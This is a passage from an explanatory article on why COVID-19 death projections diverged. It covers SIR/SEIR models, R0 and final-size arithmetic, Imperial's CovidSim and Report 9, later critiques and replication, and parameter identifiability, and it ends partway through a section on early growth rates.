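# Why COVID-19 epidemic projections diverged: deterministic compartmental models, chance and contact networks

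## How epidemic models work and how they differ

An epidemic model is a set of rules for calculating how an infection spreads through a population. In early 2020 governments used such models to estimate how many people COVID-19 might kill and how far restrictions could reduce that number. The results differed enormously. Krapivsky and Redner (2023) point out in *Epidemic Forecast Follies* that the earliest estimates for the United States ranged from tens of thousands of deaths to many millions. Reported US deaths had reached 1.175 million by September 2023, which is within that range, but the range was wide enough to include almost any outcome.

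COVID-19 projections diverged partly because little was known about the new virus and partly because modelers used different kinds of models, with different assumptions about what people and governments would do. Telling these causes apart takes a little arithmetic, most of it about a century old.

### The SIR and SEIR equations

Most epidemic models descend from one that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population into three groups, or compartments: susceptible people, who can still catch the disease; infectious people, who can pass it on; and removed people, who have recovered with immunity or died. The initials give the model its name, SIR. If s, i and r stand for the share of the population in each compartment, then in the notation of Siegenfeld, Kollepara and Bar-Yam (2021), in *Modeling complex systems*, the shares change as follows:

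ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i

dr/dt = γ·i

The left side of each line is how fast a share rises or falls. The term β·s·i is the flow of new infections. Each infectious person has β (beta) contacts a day that would transmit the virus if the other person were susceptible. Only a fraction s of those contacts are with susceptible people, so each infectious person causes β·s new infections a day. Multiplying by i gives the flow for the whole population. This flow leaves the susceptible compartment and enters the infectious one, so it has a minus sign in one line and a plus sign in the next. γ (gamma) is the rate at which infectious people recover or die, and 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious.

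At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially. As s falls, more contacts are with people who have already had the disease, so growth slows and infections eventually decline. This depends on strong simplifications. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and equally easy to infect. Shares vary smoothly, as if people were a fluid. β never changes, which means nobody changes their behavior in response to the epidemic.

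People who catch COVID-19 do not become infectious at once; Diallo, Ezzinbi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, put the delay at about four days. The SEIR model allows for it with a fourth compartment, e, for exposed people who carry the virus but cannot yet spread it:

ds/dt = −β·s·i

de/dt = β·s·i − σ·e

di/dt = σ·e − γ·i

dr/dt = γ·i

Here σ (sigma) is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and 1/σ is the average delay. Modellers can add as many compartments as they like. *Rarely Just About One Model* (Zuchowski, 2024) describes families of models built by extending an older model with compartments for people without symptoms, in quarantine or in hospital. The model that Diallo and colleagues analyse has 13 compartments, several of them for successive stages of a hospital or intensive-care stay.

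### Reproduction numbers and the size of an epidemic

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. In the SIR model it equals β/γ, the daily rate of transmission multiplied by the number of days a person stays infectious. If each case infects an average of 0.48 people a day for five days, R0 is 2.4.

Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R0 is not a biological constant. It depends on how people live, and researchers rarely measure it directly. They infer it through a model, and their choice of model affects the result. Suppose cases double every five days and people stay infectious for five days on average. The formulas from Siegenfeld and colleagues then give an R0 of about 1.7 with SIR and about 2.6 with SEIR, if the exposed stage lasts four days. The SEIR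 figure is higher because the exposed stage makes each round of infection take longer, so each case must infect more people to produce the same growth in cases.

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects at a given moment, after immunity, behaviour and public measures have acted. Infections rise while R is above 1 and fall while it is below 1. R has several competing definitions, which *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* gives as one reason published estimates differ. R can drop below 1 because too few susceptible people remain or because people have fewer contacts. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) stress in *Wrong but Useful* that the consequences are very different, because a fall in contacts slows the disease without reducing the number of people at risk, so the epidemic can return when contacts resume.

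If immunity alone does the work, R equals R0·s. It reaches 1 when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, which means that the immune share has risen to

1 − 1/R0.

Epidemiologists call this the herd immunity threshold. For an R0 of 2.4 it is 58%. Infections stop growing at this threshold, which people often mistake for the end of the epidemic. In an unchecked epidemic, the number of infectious people peaks at that point. Each of them infects slightly fewer than one other person on average, so many more people are infected before transmission dies out.

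The share of the population that has caught the disease by the end is the final size, z. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, derive it by counting. In a population of N people, z·N catch the disease. Each of them transmits to R0 people on average, counting transmissions wasted on someone already immune, so the epidemic produces R0·z·N transmissions in all. Spread at random over N people, that comes to R0·z per person. When random events arrive at an average of R0·z per person, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0·z). The people who receive none are exactly those who escape infection, a share of 1 − z. Therefore

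z = 1 − exp(−R0·z).

The SIR equations give the same result. Dividing the first by the third gives ds/dr = −R0·s, so s = exp(−R0·r). At the end of the epidemic, s = 1 − z and r = z, so 1 − z = exp(−R0·z). *The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* includes a similar derivation.

Since z appears on both sides, the practical way to solve the equation is to guess a value for z and repeatedly substitute the result back in. With R0 at 2.4 and a first guess of 1, the right-hand side gives 0.909. Substituting 0.909 gives 0.887, then 0.881, and the values settle at about 0.88. So an unchecked epidemic would infect about 88% of the population, 30 percentage points more than the herd immunity threshold.

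| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 51% |
| 1.8 | 44% | 73% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 80% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 88% |
| 2.6 | 62% | 90% |

To get from infections to deaths, modellers need the infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of all infected people who die. Because this includes people who never took a test, the IFR is lower than the ratio of deaths to confirmed cases and much harder to estimate early on. In an epidemic that runs its full course, deaths equal population times final size times IFR, so doubling the IFR doubles the deaths. R0 matters less, because raising it from 2.0 to 2.6 adds only about an eighth to the number infected. A dispute over R0 within that range therefore cannot explain why one projection gives tens of thousands of deaths and another gives millions, but different assumptions about whether the epidemic will run its full course can.

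### Compartments or individuals, chance or no chance

Epidemic modellers choose whether to track groups or individuals and, separately, whether to treat infections as chance events. Compartmental models track groups and stochastic models include chance, so a model can be both, although public debate in 2020 often treated the two as alternatives.

The equations above are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same trajectory. That trajectory represents the average course of an epidemic in a large population. To get a range, modellers run the equations repeatedly with different values for inputs such as R0 or the rate of hospitalisation. CDC's *Infectious disease transmission models*, a guide from the US public health agency, explains that deterministic models express uncertainty this way. A deterministic model can therefore have a wide band around its central line, but the band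 reflects uncertainty about the inputs and not the effects of chance.

Siegenfeld and colleagues add chance to the SIR model while keeping its compartments and the meaning of β and γ. They replace the shares with whole numbers of people, S susceptible and I infectious, and advance time in very short steps. In each step of length Δt, one new infection occurs with probability β·(S·I/N)·Δt, one recovery occurs with probability γ·I·Δt, and otherwise nothing happens. Every run now differs, and the number of infectious people can reach zero, which a smoothly shrinking share never does.

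Lowell Reed and Wade Frost introduced random infections into epidemic models in 1928, a year after Kermack and McKendrick's paper, according to *Identifiability, Observability, Uncertainty and Bayesian System Identification of Epidemiological Models* (2024). During the pandemic, *Efficient Bayesian inference of fully stochastic epidemiological models with applications to COVID-19* (2020) fitted a compartmental model with chance at every stage to deaths in England and Wales. Krapivsky and Redner call the determinism of SIR "illusory" because its equations average over a random process.

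Network models represent people as nodes and contacts as links, rather than assuming that anyone can meet anyone. The disease can travel only along a link, so the number of links a person has limits how many people they can infect, however contagious the virus is. Someone with three links can infect at most three people, while someone with three hundred can start up to three hundred chains of infection.

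Individual-based models, which CDC and others call agent-based, simulate each person separately, with an age, a household and perhaps a school or workplace. They can use a fixed network of contacts or let people meet at random, and they suit measures that act on particular people, such as contact tracing. But they need more computing time and far more data than compartmental models. CDC advises using them in an outbreak mainly when detailed population data are already available, and starting with compartmental models when a quick estimate matters more.

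The best-known projection of 2020, from Imperial College London, came from a simulation of this kind, in which infections occurred by chance in homes, schools, workplaces and the wider community. GAO's *COVID-19 Modeling*, an explainer from the audit office of the US Congress, calls the model "SEIR-based". Both descriptions are fair, because the program tracks the state of each simulated person, and those infected move from susceptible to exposed to infectious to removed.

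Unlike these models, curve-fitting models do not represent transmission. A statistician fits a curve to the rise and fall of deaths in places where the epidemic is further along, then uses it to project deaths in places at an earlier stage. The original model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington did this with data from outbreaks in China and Italy. Holmdahl and Buckee consider the method useful for a few weeks ahead but poorly suited to longer projections, because a model without transmission has no mechanism for an epidemic to come back.

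### Projections and forecasts

A projection is an estimate of what would happen under given assumptions, while a forecast is a prediction of what will happen and can be scored against the outcome. Two projections based on different assumptions can therefore differ by a factor of ten and both be right.

The Imperial College report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), projected 2.2 million US deaths in "the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Two weeks later, White House advisers projected 100,000 to 240,000 deaths with strict social distancing in place, as Axios reported in *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths* (2020). The projections differed mainly because they assumed different responses to the epidemic.

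The projection of 2.2 million deaths assumed that Americans would not change their behaviour. They did, so the eventual count of 1.175 million neither confirms nor refutes the projection. A critic has to test such a projection's inputs and its assumptions about how the disease spreads, either of which can be wrong.

### What "overdeterministic" means

Critics of the early projections have called the models behind them "overdeterministic", a term that conflates two largely unrelated complaints.

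One is that the models had too many assumed parameters for the data. Every new compartment adds at least one rate, and early in an epidemic there may be little to estimate it from except a short series of deaths and hospital admissions. A parameter is identifiable if the available data can determine its value. In a small example from Diallo and colleagues, people have separate transmission rates before symptoms, with mild illness and with severe illness, but the three rates affect R0 only through a single weighted sum. Hospital totals can determine that sum without determining the three rates. In such a case a modeller must assume values, and the finished model appears to be based on more data than it is.

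The other complaint is that deterministic models leave out chance. They produce one trajectory for each set of inputs, whereas a real outbreak may die out or grow rapidly depending on whom the first few cases happen to meet. *Predicting the diversity of early epidemic spread on networks* (2021) argues that even deterministic models with realistic mixing omit the randomness of transmission, which matters most early in an outbreak. Critics who make this complaint usually want models to include contact networks as well as chance.

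Siegenfeld and colleagues argue that compartmental models tend to add stages of disease, which change little, while leaving out chance and differences between people, which can change a great deal. Fixing the first problem makes a model simpler, but fixing the second makes it more complex. The basic SIR model has only two parameters but is fully deterministic. An individual-based simulation includes chance, households and workplaces, but needs many assumed numbers to run. Siegenfeld and colleagues therefore extend their warning to network and agent-based models, where the greater detail gives modellers more opportunities to elaborate the wrong thing.

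## Where the projection of half a million British deaths came from

The projection of half a million British deaths comes from an Imperial College report published on 16 March 2020, usually known as Report 9. Ferguson and colleagues calculated that if neither governments nor the public did anything to slow the virus, 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States would catch it, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

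Report 9 also projected as few as 5,600 British deaths over two years under its strictest measures. With no measures and a slightly higher R0, the same model projected 550,000, almost a hundred times as many.

The projection of half a million British deaths came from CovidSim, which is a stochastic, individual-based model, not a deterministic compartmental one. But the figure depends little on the model's detail, because one equation with two numbers gives a similar result.

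### How CovidSim simulates an epidemic

Imperial's researchers adapted CovidSim from a program they had written to plan for pandemic influenza. Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led the team, described it in his written evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023).

The program first builds an artificial population. It divides the map into squares one kilometre across and fills them with simulated people whose ages and household sizes match the census. It then assigns them to schools, universities or workplaces at distances that fit commuting data.

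The team then introduced the virus by assuming that infections began arriving in early January 2020, in numbers that doubled every five days. They adjusted those numbers until simulated deaths matched the deaths Britain had reported by 14 March, of which there were only 20.

From then on, infectious people can pass the virus to people they live with, people at their school or workplace, and people they meet at random in the community, where those near each other are more likely to meet. For each contact between an infectious and a susceptible person, the model determines at random, with a given probability, whether infection occurs. With the team's settings, about a third of transmission happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community.

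The team had little COVID-19 data for that split, so they relied on influenza data. They doubled the contact rate in schools because this had reproduced the number of children who fell ill in past influenza pandemics, and they assumed that children caught the new virus as easily as adults. Ferguson later acknowledged that children under 14 had been less susceptible in the first wave, so the model probably overstated the benefit of closing schools.

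Simulated people also differ in how infectious they are. The program draws each person's infectiousness from a skewed gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a shape parameter of 0.25. The standard deviation is twice the mean, so most cases infect few people or none and a small number infect many. CovidSim therefore already included chance, superspreading and a network of overlapping households and workplaces, the features that critics of compartmental models wanted to add.

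Finally, the program simulates the illness. Symptoms begin 5.1 days after infection on average, and people become infectious about 12 hours before that. On average, 6.5 days pass between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. About 4.4% of infected people need hospital treatment, 30% of those need critical care, and half of the critical-care patients die. These deaths amount to 0.66% of all infections, and deaths among other hospital patients bring the IFR to 0.9%. The risk of death rises with age, from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over 80. Survivors become immune.

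### Two inputs and one equation

Without any measures, the final-size equation gives nearly the same death toll as all this machinery. Report 9's central value for R0 was 2.4, which came from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. At that value an unchecked epidemic infects about 88% of the population. With an IFR of 0.9% and a population of about 66 million,

0.88 × 66,000,000 × 0.009 ≈ 520,000 deaths.

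CovidSim projected 510,000 deaths. The match is slightly lucky, because CovidSim infected only 81% of the population, probably because simulated people have many of their contacts with housemates and colleagues who have already had the virus. Using 81% instead of 88% in the calculation gives 480,000 deaths. An IFR of about 0.95% would give 510,000, so rounding in the published 0.9% may explain most of the remaining difference.

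For the United States, with about 330 million people, the same calculation gives 2.6 million deaths, compared with CovidSim's 2.2 million. Part of this gap again comes from the smaller share of people infected in CovidSim. The rest is probably because Americans are younger on average than Britons.

Ferguson made the same argument to the Inquiry. He wrote that every epidemic model used by the government's modelling committee would project infections in 80% or more of the population at an R0 of 2.5 or higher. With an IFR of 0.9% to 1%, that means about 500,000 British deaths. His team later repeated the British calculations with a simpler compartmental model and the final-size equation and got almost identical results, and a compartmental model at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine gave very similar ones. The choice between CovidSim and a deterministic model therefore made little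 difference to the projected number of deaths.

The IFR mattered most and was the harder input to estimate. In early February 2020 the team put the death rate among China's recognised cases at 18%, but nobody knew how many mild infections the Chinese figures had missed. The team could estimate this from twelve repatriation flights from Wuhan, because the receiving countries tested everyone on board, with or without symptoms. From the share who tested positive, the team estimated that about 1% of Wuhan's population was carrying the virus at the peak, and that official counts included only one infection in 19. Dividing 18% by 19 gives an IFR of just under 1%. With more data the team settled on 0.7% for China, then adjusted it to 0.9% for Britain's older population, with an uncertainty range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

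With no action, about 230,000 people would die at the low end of that range and about 790,000 at the high end. Ferguson gave the example of an IFR of 0.1%, at which Britain would have expected about 50,000 deaths and could have considered slowing the epidemic but letting it run its course.

Later evidence supported the IFR estimate of 0.9%, which was, if anything, low. Imperial's antibody survey put the IFR in England's first wave at 0.9% without care-home deaths and 1.43% with them, and other estimates that Ferguson cites for England or the UK fall between 1.07% and 1.57%.

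It also assumed that hospitals could treat everyone. In the no-action scenario, demand for critical care peaked at more than 30 times the supply, yet the team did not raise the IFR to allow for untreated patients. Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, did so in a paper for government advisers that March. He assumed that the IFR would rise four- or fivefold once demand exceeded hospital capacity, and projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths even though people in his model voluntarily reduced their contacts. Ferguson thought these extra assumptions were hard to defend in detail. He told the Inquiry that the IFR did rise when hospitals came under pressure, but by less than Riley had assumed.

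R0 has much less influence on the no-action total. In the final-size equation, even raising R0 from 2 to 3 increases deaths by less than a fifth, because most people are already infected at an R0 of 2.

CovidSim's projected death toll was more sensitive to R0 than the equation's. With no action taken, it rose by a third, from 410,000 at an R0 of 2.0 to 550,000 at 2.6, while the equation gives a rise of 14%. One plausible reason is that the simulation distinguishes people by age and contacts. A more contagious virus reaches more of the people with few contacts, many of whom are old and at high risk of dying. Even so, the total varied far more across the plausible range for the IFR than across the range for R0.

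### Why the totals diverged once measures were included

CovidSim's advantage was that it could simulate specific measures, such as quarantining a particular household or closing a particular school. A compartmental model usually has to represent both measures as a reduction in the overall contact rate.

Ferguson and colleagues simulated five measures, singly and in combination:

- People with symptoms isolate at home for seven days.
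- Everyone in their household stays at home for 14 days.
- People over 70 reduce their contacts.
- The whole population reduces its contacts outside home, school and work by 75%.
- Schools and most universities close.

The team had to make assumptions about compliance with each measure and its side effects. For household quarantine, it assumed that half of households would comply, and that those households would cut their contacts in the community by 75% but double their contacts at home. Hardly any of these measures had been tested in a randomised trial, so the team based its numbers on observational studies, contact surveys and judgement.

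Report 9 sorted the combinations into two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, so that immunity builds up and eventually ends it. Suppression pushes R below 1, so that cases fall while most people are still susceptible.

In the mitigation scenarios, most measures lasted three months. The best combination was isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s. At an R0 of 2.4, it halved projected British deaths to about 258,000 and cut peak demand for intensive care by two-thirds. The reduced peak was still eight times what hospitals could supply, even with emergency beds.

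Adding measures sometimes increased the projected deaths. When schools and universities closed as well, the total rose to between 347,000 and 363,000. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran these scenarios at the University of Edinburgh and traced the increase to school closures suppressing the first wave, which left more people susceptible. When schools reopened, infections surged among the young, so many people were infectious when the over-70s then resumed their contacts. Most of the population was eventually infected in all the mitigation scenarios, so the death toll depended largely on which age groups caught the virus.

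The suppression scenarios ran for two years. Distancing and school closures began when weekly COVID-19 cases in intensive care passed a set trigger, and stopped when cases fell to a quarter of that level. Isolation and household quarantine continued throughout. The British death totals below are for the lowest trigger, 60 cases a week.

| R0 | No action | Isolation, household quarantine and general distancing | The same, plus school and university closures |
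|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 5,600 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 62,000 | 6,900 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000 | 8,700 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 12,000 |

Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased projected deaths by a third without measures, but more than doubled them with either package. The packages' low totals also required long restrictions. At an R0 of 2.4, even the strictest package kept general distancing in force for at least 71% of the two years.

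Report 9 nevertheless called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) explains that "viable" meant meeting the government's aim of keeping the health service from being overwhelmed. Ferguson described suppression as the least bad option and said it committed the country to restrictions until vaccines arrived.

The final-size equation shows why R0 has so much more influence once measures are in place. Suppose that measures hold the reproduction number at some value R for the whole epidemic, leaving aside the effect of growing immunity. The equation then gives these totals for a population of 66 million:

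| R | Share infected | Deaths at IFR 0.4% | Deaths at IFR 0.9% | Deaths at IFR 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| 1.3 | 42% | 110,000 | 250,000 | 390,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 150,000 | 350,000 | 540,000 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 210,000 | 470,000 | 740,000 |
| 2.4 | 88% | 230,000 | 520,000 | 810,000 |
| 3.0 | 94% | 250,000 | 560,000 | 870,000 |

Between R = 2.4 and R = 3.0 the deaths hardly change. Between 1.1 and 1.5 they more than triple, and below 1 there is no large epidemic at all. Differentiating the equation gives the slope:

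dz/dR = z(1 − z) / (1 − R(1 − z)).

The term R(1 − z) is the reproduction number at the end of the epidemic, when a share 1 − z of the population is still susceptible. After an epidemic with R = 2.4 it is about 0.3, so an extra infection leads to few others. After one with R = 1.1 it is about 0.9, so an extra infection starts a long chain of others. The denominator is then close to zero, which makes the slope steep. Raising R from 2.4 to 2.5 adds about 1.4 percentage points to the share infected, while raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 adds about 14.

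Suppose three modellers agree that a set of measures will cut transmission by 55% for as long as necessary, but disagree about R0. With an R0 of 2.0, R falls to 0.9 and the outbreak fades. With 2.4, R is 1.08 and 14% of the population catches the virus, which means about 86,000 deaths at an IFR of 0.9%. With 2.6, R is 1.17, 28% are infected and about 164,000 people die. Without measures, their projections would have differed much less, at 470,000, 520,000 and 540,000 deaths.

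Disagreement about how much the measures would reduce transmission has the same effect. Two modellers who expect cuts of 50% and 60% will project very different epidemics from the same R0, and in March 2020 nobody could say which of them was right.

### How much the other inputs matter

CovidSim takes many inputs besides R0 and the IFR. Its public version has 940 input parameters, which makes it an obvious target for the complaint that epidemic models contain too many assumptions. Many of these parameters, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations.

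Computational scientists in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland tested how much the rest mattered. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 parameters to explore and kept the 19 that had a noticeable effect. They gave each a plausible range and ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. Both scenarios included isolation, quarantine, distancing and school closures, but one had an R0 of 2.4 and early triggers for the restrictions, while the other had an R0 of 2.6 and late triggers.

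The results varied far more than the inputs. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged 0.20 for the inputs but was 0.61 for deaths in the early-trigger scenario and 0.39 in the late-trigger one. The model therefore amplified the uncertainty about threefold in the first scenario and twofold in the second. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths for the early-trigger scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few gave five or six times as many. In the late-trigger scenario, a single run with Report 9's settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with other plausible settings reached that number in fewer than 200.

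A simple model can also amplify errors, so this amplification is not necessarily a defect of large models. In the final-size equation, which has a single parameter, a 1% error in R changes the share infected by about 3% when R is 1.3 but by only 0.4% when R is 2.4. The comparison is loose because the researchers varied 19 inputs at once, but both of their scenarios held transmission near the threshold, where even the simplest model is very sensitive to R. Their results are weak evidence about the no-action total, which they did not test.

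Three of the 19 inputs accounted for about 50% of the variance in deaths in the early-trigger scenario and 67% in the late-trigger one. They were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolate, and how much distancing reduces contacts in the community. The last two describe how well measures work. Removing hundreds of minor parameters would have made CovidSim easier to understand but left most of this uncertainty in place.

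Even the wider ranges missed the recorded UK deaths, which rose sooner and higher than in most of the simulations, although the late-trigger scenario came closer. The researchers had fixed R0 and the triggers within each scenario, so their ranges left out two of the largest sources of uncertainty. They also pointed out that Report 9 had never claimed to forecast deaths over the coming months.

Chance made much less difference. A stochastic program uses a number called a random seed to determine its sequence of random events, so changing the seed produces a different epidemic from the same assumptions. When Rice and colleagues compared runs with different seeds, total deaths and demand for intensive-care beds varied by around 5%, and the timing of the peak varied by about five days. Random differences largely cancelled out because these mitigation scenarios involved hundreds of thousands of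 deaths. The timing for a single town could shift by months, and Rice and colleagues expected chance events such as superspreading to become critical when R is close to 1.

Report 9 gave one number for each scenario, with no range. The complaint about a single predetermined trajectory is therefore partly justified as a criticism of how the team presented its results, although it misdescribes the model. Ferguson accepted that the team had done little sensitivity analysis, because the program was slow and time was short. He also thought they could have stated in the text that deaths are proportional to the IFR, which was clear to the government's advisers but not to every reader.

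### The Edinburgh replication

Rice and colleagues at Edinburgh set out to reproduce the information that ministers had in March 2020. For each scenario, they averaged ten runs of a rewritten public version of CovidSim. Their results closely matched Report 9's, and no mitigation scenario brought deaths below 200,000. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon have released the files needed to regenerate the original tables, under the title *CovidSim Report 9*. The files have a certificate from CODECHECK, an independent check that published code gives the published results.

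A successful replication shows that the program does what its developers said it does, but not that its assumptions were right. The Edinburgh team found that Report 9 had underestimated how fast the epidemic would spread. To match the deaths that followed, they had to start the epidemic earlier and raise R0 to between 3.0 and 3.5, above the report's range. They acknowledged that changing other parameters might have fitted the data as well.

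A higher R0 would have changed the no-action projection very little. In the final-size equation, raising R0 from 2.4 to 3.5 increases the share infected from 88% to 97% and deaths from about 520,000 to about 570,000. But a higher R0 would have made suppression much harder, because bringing R down to 1 requires blocking 58% of transmission when R0 is 2.4, 67% when it is 3.0 and 71% when it is 3.5. Ferguson, who later put R0 at 2.8 to 3, told the Inquiry that at such values only the strictest package in Report 9 could have been expected to work.

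In Imperial's news report on the replication, Scheuber and van Elsland quote Graeme Ackland, the Edinburgh study's senior author, who called the model "remarkably accurate" with hindsight. The good fit depended on an R0 and a start date chosen after the deaths had occurred. It shows that CovidSim could reproduce the first wave, but not that anyone could have used it to forecast that wave in early March.

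The philosopher Robert Northcott reaches nearly the opposite verdict in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad* (2022). He argues that CovidSim had no record of successful prediction and treated relationships as stable when they change from place to place and from month to month. He accepts that its projections were conditional, but argues that being untestable is a weakness in a model, and that CovidSim did badly in scenarios close to actual policy. In late March 2020, for example, Ferguson told Parliament that UK deaths would reach about 20,000, which was far too low. Northcott also cites claims that the model overestimated deaths in Sweden, although Ferguson says the Uppsala University analysis of Swedish policy used a different program.

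Northcott's objection is strongest against the scenarios with measures. Their totals depended on how far people would cut their contacts and for how long, which varies from one country to the next. The objection is weaker against the no-action figure. Nobody can test that figure directly, but it requires only an R0 well above 2, an IFR near 1% and a population without immunity. Later evidence supported the first two, and the third was a reasonable assumption about a new virus.

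### The dispute over the doubling time

Some of Ferguson's fellow modellers complained more specifically that Imperial had misjudged how fast the epidemic was growing. Thomas House, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, told the Inquiry of "multiple serious errors" in models and estimates presented to the government. House did not list them, but Ferguson, in his second statement, took them to include estimates of the doubling time before the week of 16 March.

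Small differences in the doubling time, the time infections take to double, compound quickly. In two weeks, an epidemic grows sevenfold if it doubles every five days, tenfold if it doubles every 4.2 days, and 25-fold if it doubles every three days. Report 9's scenarios had doubling times from 5 days, at an R0 of 2.0, to 3.8 days, at an R0 of 2.6. Estimates from several public websites and one or two of the government's modelling groups were about three days, and Rice and colleagues also considered three days possible.

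In his first statement, Ferguson replied that the three-day estimate came from unreliable data. Total confirmed UK cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, which implies a doubling time of 3.1 days. But testing was expanding quickly that week, so some of the increase came from finding a larger share of infections. Using cumulative totals and reporting dates distorts such estimates further.

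He preferred hospital figures. Daily counts of newly diagnosed patients in English hospitals from 16 to 22 March give a doubling time of 3.7 days. Since people entered hospital about nine days after infection, this reflects how fast the virus was spreading between 7 and 13 March, before any national restrictions. A single week is a short period for this estimate because counts vary with the day of the week. Comparing that week's 2,836 patients with the next week's 9,117 gives 4.2 days, but the first restrictions may have slowed growth by then.

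Ferguson concluded that the doubling time was between 3.7 and 4.2 days and that this was "within the range explored by Report 9". The lower figure is just outside that range, and the rest of the interval is at its fast end, as he acknowledged elsewhere. His evidence counts against a three-day doubling time, but it also confirms that growth was faster than most of the report's scenarios assumed. He attributed part of the difference to a mutation that had made the virus in Europe more transmissible than the one in Wuhan.

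Poor surveillance led to a bigger error. On 11 March the most detailed national list of cases included only 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. Even if that number had doubled every three days, it would have reached only about 160 by 21 March, when hospitals reported 2,156 COVID-19 patients. Ferguson estimated that the list had missed more than 90% of hospital cases, and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than the list suggested.

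This did not change the no-action total, because an epidemic that starts two weeks earlier still infects the same number of people. But it undermined the suppression scenarios. The latest trigger in Report 9 was 400 intensive-care cases in a week, and Britain had passed it by 22 March, a day before the government announced a lockdown. Suppression therefore began later than in any scenario the team had modelled, and first-wave deaths exceeded the suppression projections.

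## What added compartments do to a forecast

One complaint about epidemic models was that they had too many assumed parameters for the data. Compartmental models are better for testing this than CovidSim, which has 940 inputs, because a modeller can add one compartment at a time and see which numbers in the forecast change.

### From infections to hospital beds and deaths

The SEIR model needs three numbers: the transmission rate, the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious) and the infectious period. It projects infections, but governments also wanted to know about hospital beds and deaths. Mena, Velasco-Hernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Using posterior predictive distributions to analyse epidemic models*, extended it for Mexico City with compartments for people in hospital (H), in a critical condition (C) and dead (D):

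dH/dt = (1 − m)·I/τi + (1 − f)·C/τc − H/τh

dC/dt = c·H/τh − C/τc

dD/dt = f·C/τc

I is the number of infectious people, and τi, τh and τc are the average days people spend infectious, in hospital and in a critical condition. A share m of infections is mild and never needs hospital treatment. A share c of hospital patients becomes critical. A share f of critical patients dies, and the rest go back to an ordinary ward.

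The table adds these compartments one at a time, along with one for infectious people without symptoms, which Mena and colleagues left out.

| Compartment added | New parameters | Running total | What early data could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEIR) | Transmission rate, latent period, infectious period | 3 | One combination of the three, from the growth of cases |
| Infectious without symptoms | Share of infections without symptoms, how infectious these people are, how long they take to recover | 6 | Very little, unless someone tests a whole group |
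| Hospital | Share of infections needing hospital, length of stay | 8 | Length of stay, but not the share, because the number of infections is unknown |
| Critical care | Share of patients who become critical, length of stay | 10 | Both, from hospital records |
| Death | Share of critical patients who die | 11 | The share, once enough patients have recovered or died |

Dividing a population into age groups adds many parameters to a model. *Revisiting the Linear Chain Trick in epidemiological models* (2024) describes a model with eight disease states in which each age group has 12 parameters, such as the length of each stage and the chance of moving to a worse one. Each group also has a contact rate with every group, including itself. The model therefore has 13 parameters with one age group and 108 with six.

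The hospital, critical-care and death compartments cannot change how many people catch the virus in Mena and colleagues' model, because H, C and D do not appear in its equations for susceptible, exposed and infectious people. They only convert infections into patients and deaths. Following one infected person through the equations gives the infection fatality ratio:

IFR = (1 − m)·c·f / (1 − c·(1 − f)).

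The denominator allows for patients who return to a ward and become critical again. If 4.4% of infections need hospital treatment, 30% of patients become critical and half of those die, the IFR is 0.78%. It is also 0.78% if the three figures are 2.2%, 50% and 55%. Both versions project the same number of deaths, so death counts cannot show which is correct, but the first projects twice as many hospital admissions. Admissions data would help to choose between them, so a hospital compartment adds parameters to a model but can also let it use more data.

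### One growth rate, two values of R0

*Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (Gallo, Frasca and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways in which data can fail to determine a model's parameters. A model is structurally unidentifiable if different parameter values produce exactly the same measured curves, so even perfect data could not determine them. It is practically unidentifiable if perfect data could determine the values but real data cannot, because very different values produce nearly the same curves.

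The early growth of an epidemic is a good example of the practical problem. While almost everyone is susceptible, s is close to 1 and the middle equations of the SEIR model become

de/dt = β·i − σ·e

di/dt = σ·e − γ·i.

Suppose both groups grow exponentially at the same rate r, so that de/dt = r·e and di/dt = r·i. Then (r + σ)·e = β·i and (r + γ)·i = σ·e. Multiplying the two and cancelling e and i gives (r + σ)(r + γ) = β·σ. Dividing by σ·γ gives

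R0 = β/γ = (1 + r·latent period)(1 + r·infectious period).

Case counts give the growth rate r, but not the two periods. If cases double every three days, r is ln 2 / 3, or 0.231 a day. Both columns below match that rate exactly.

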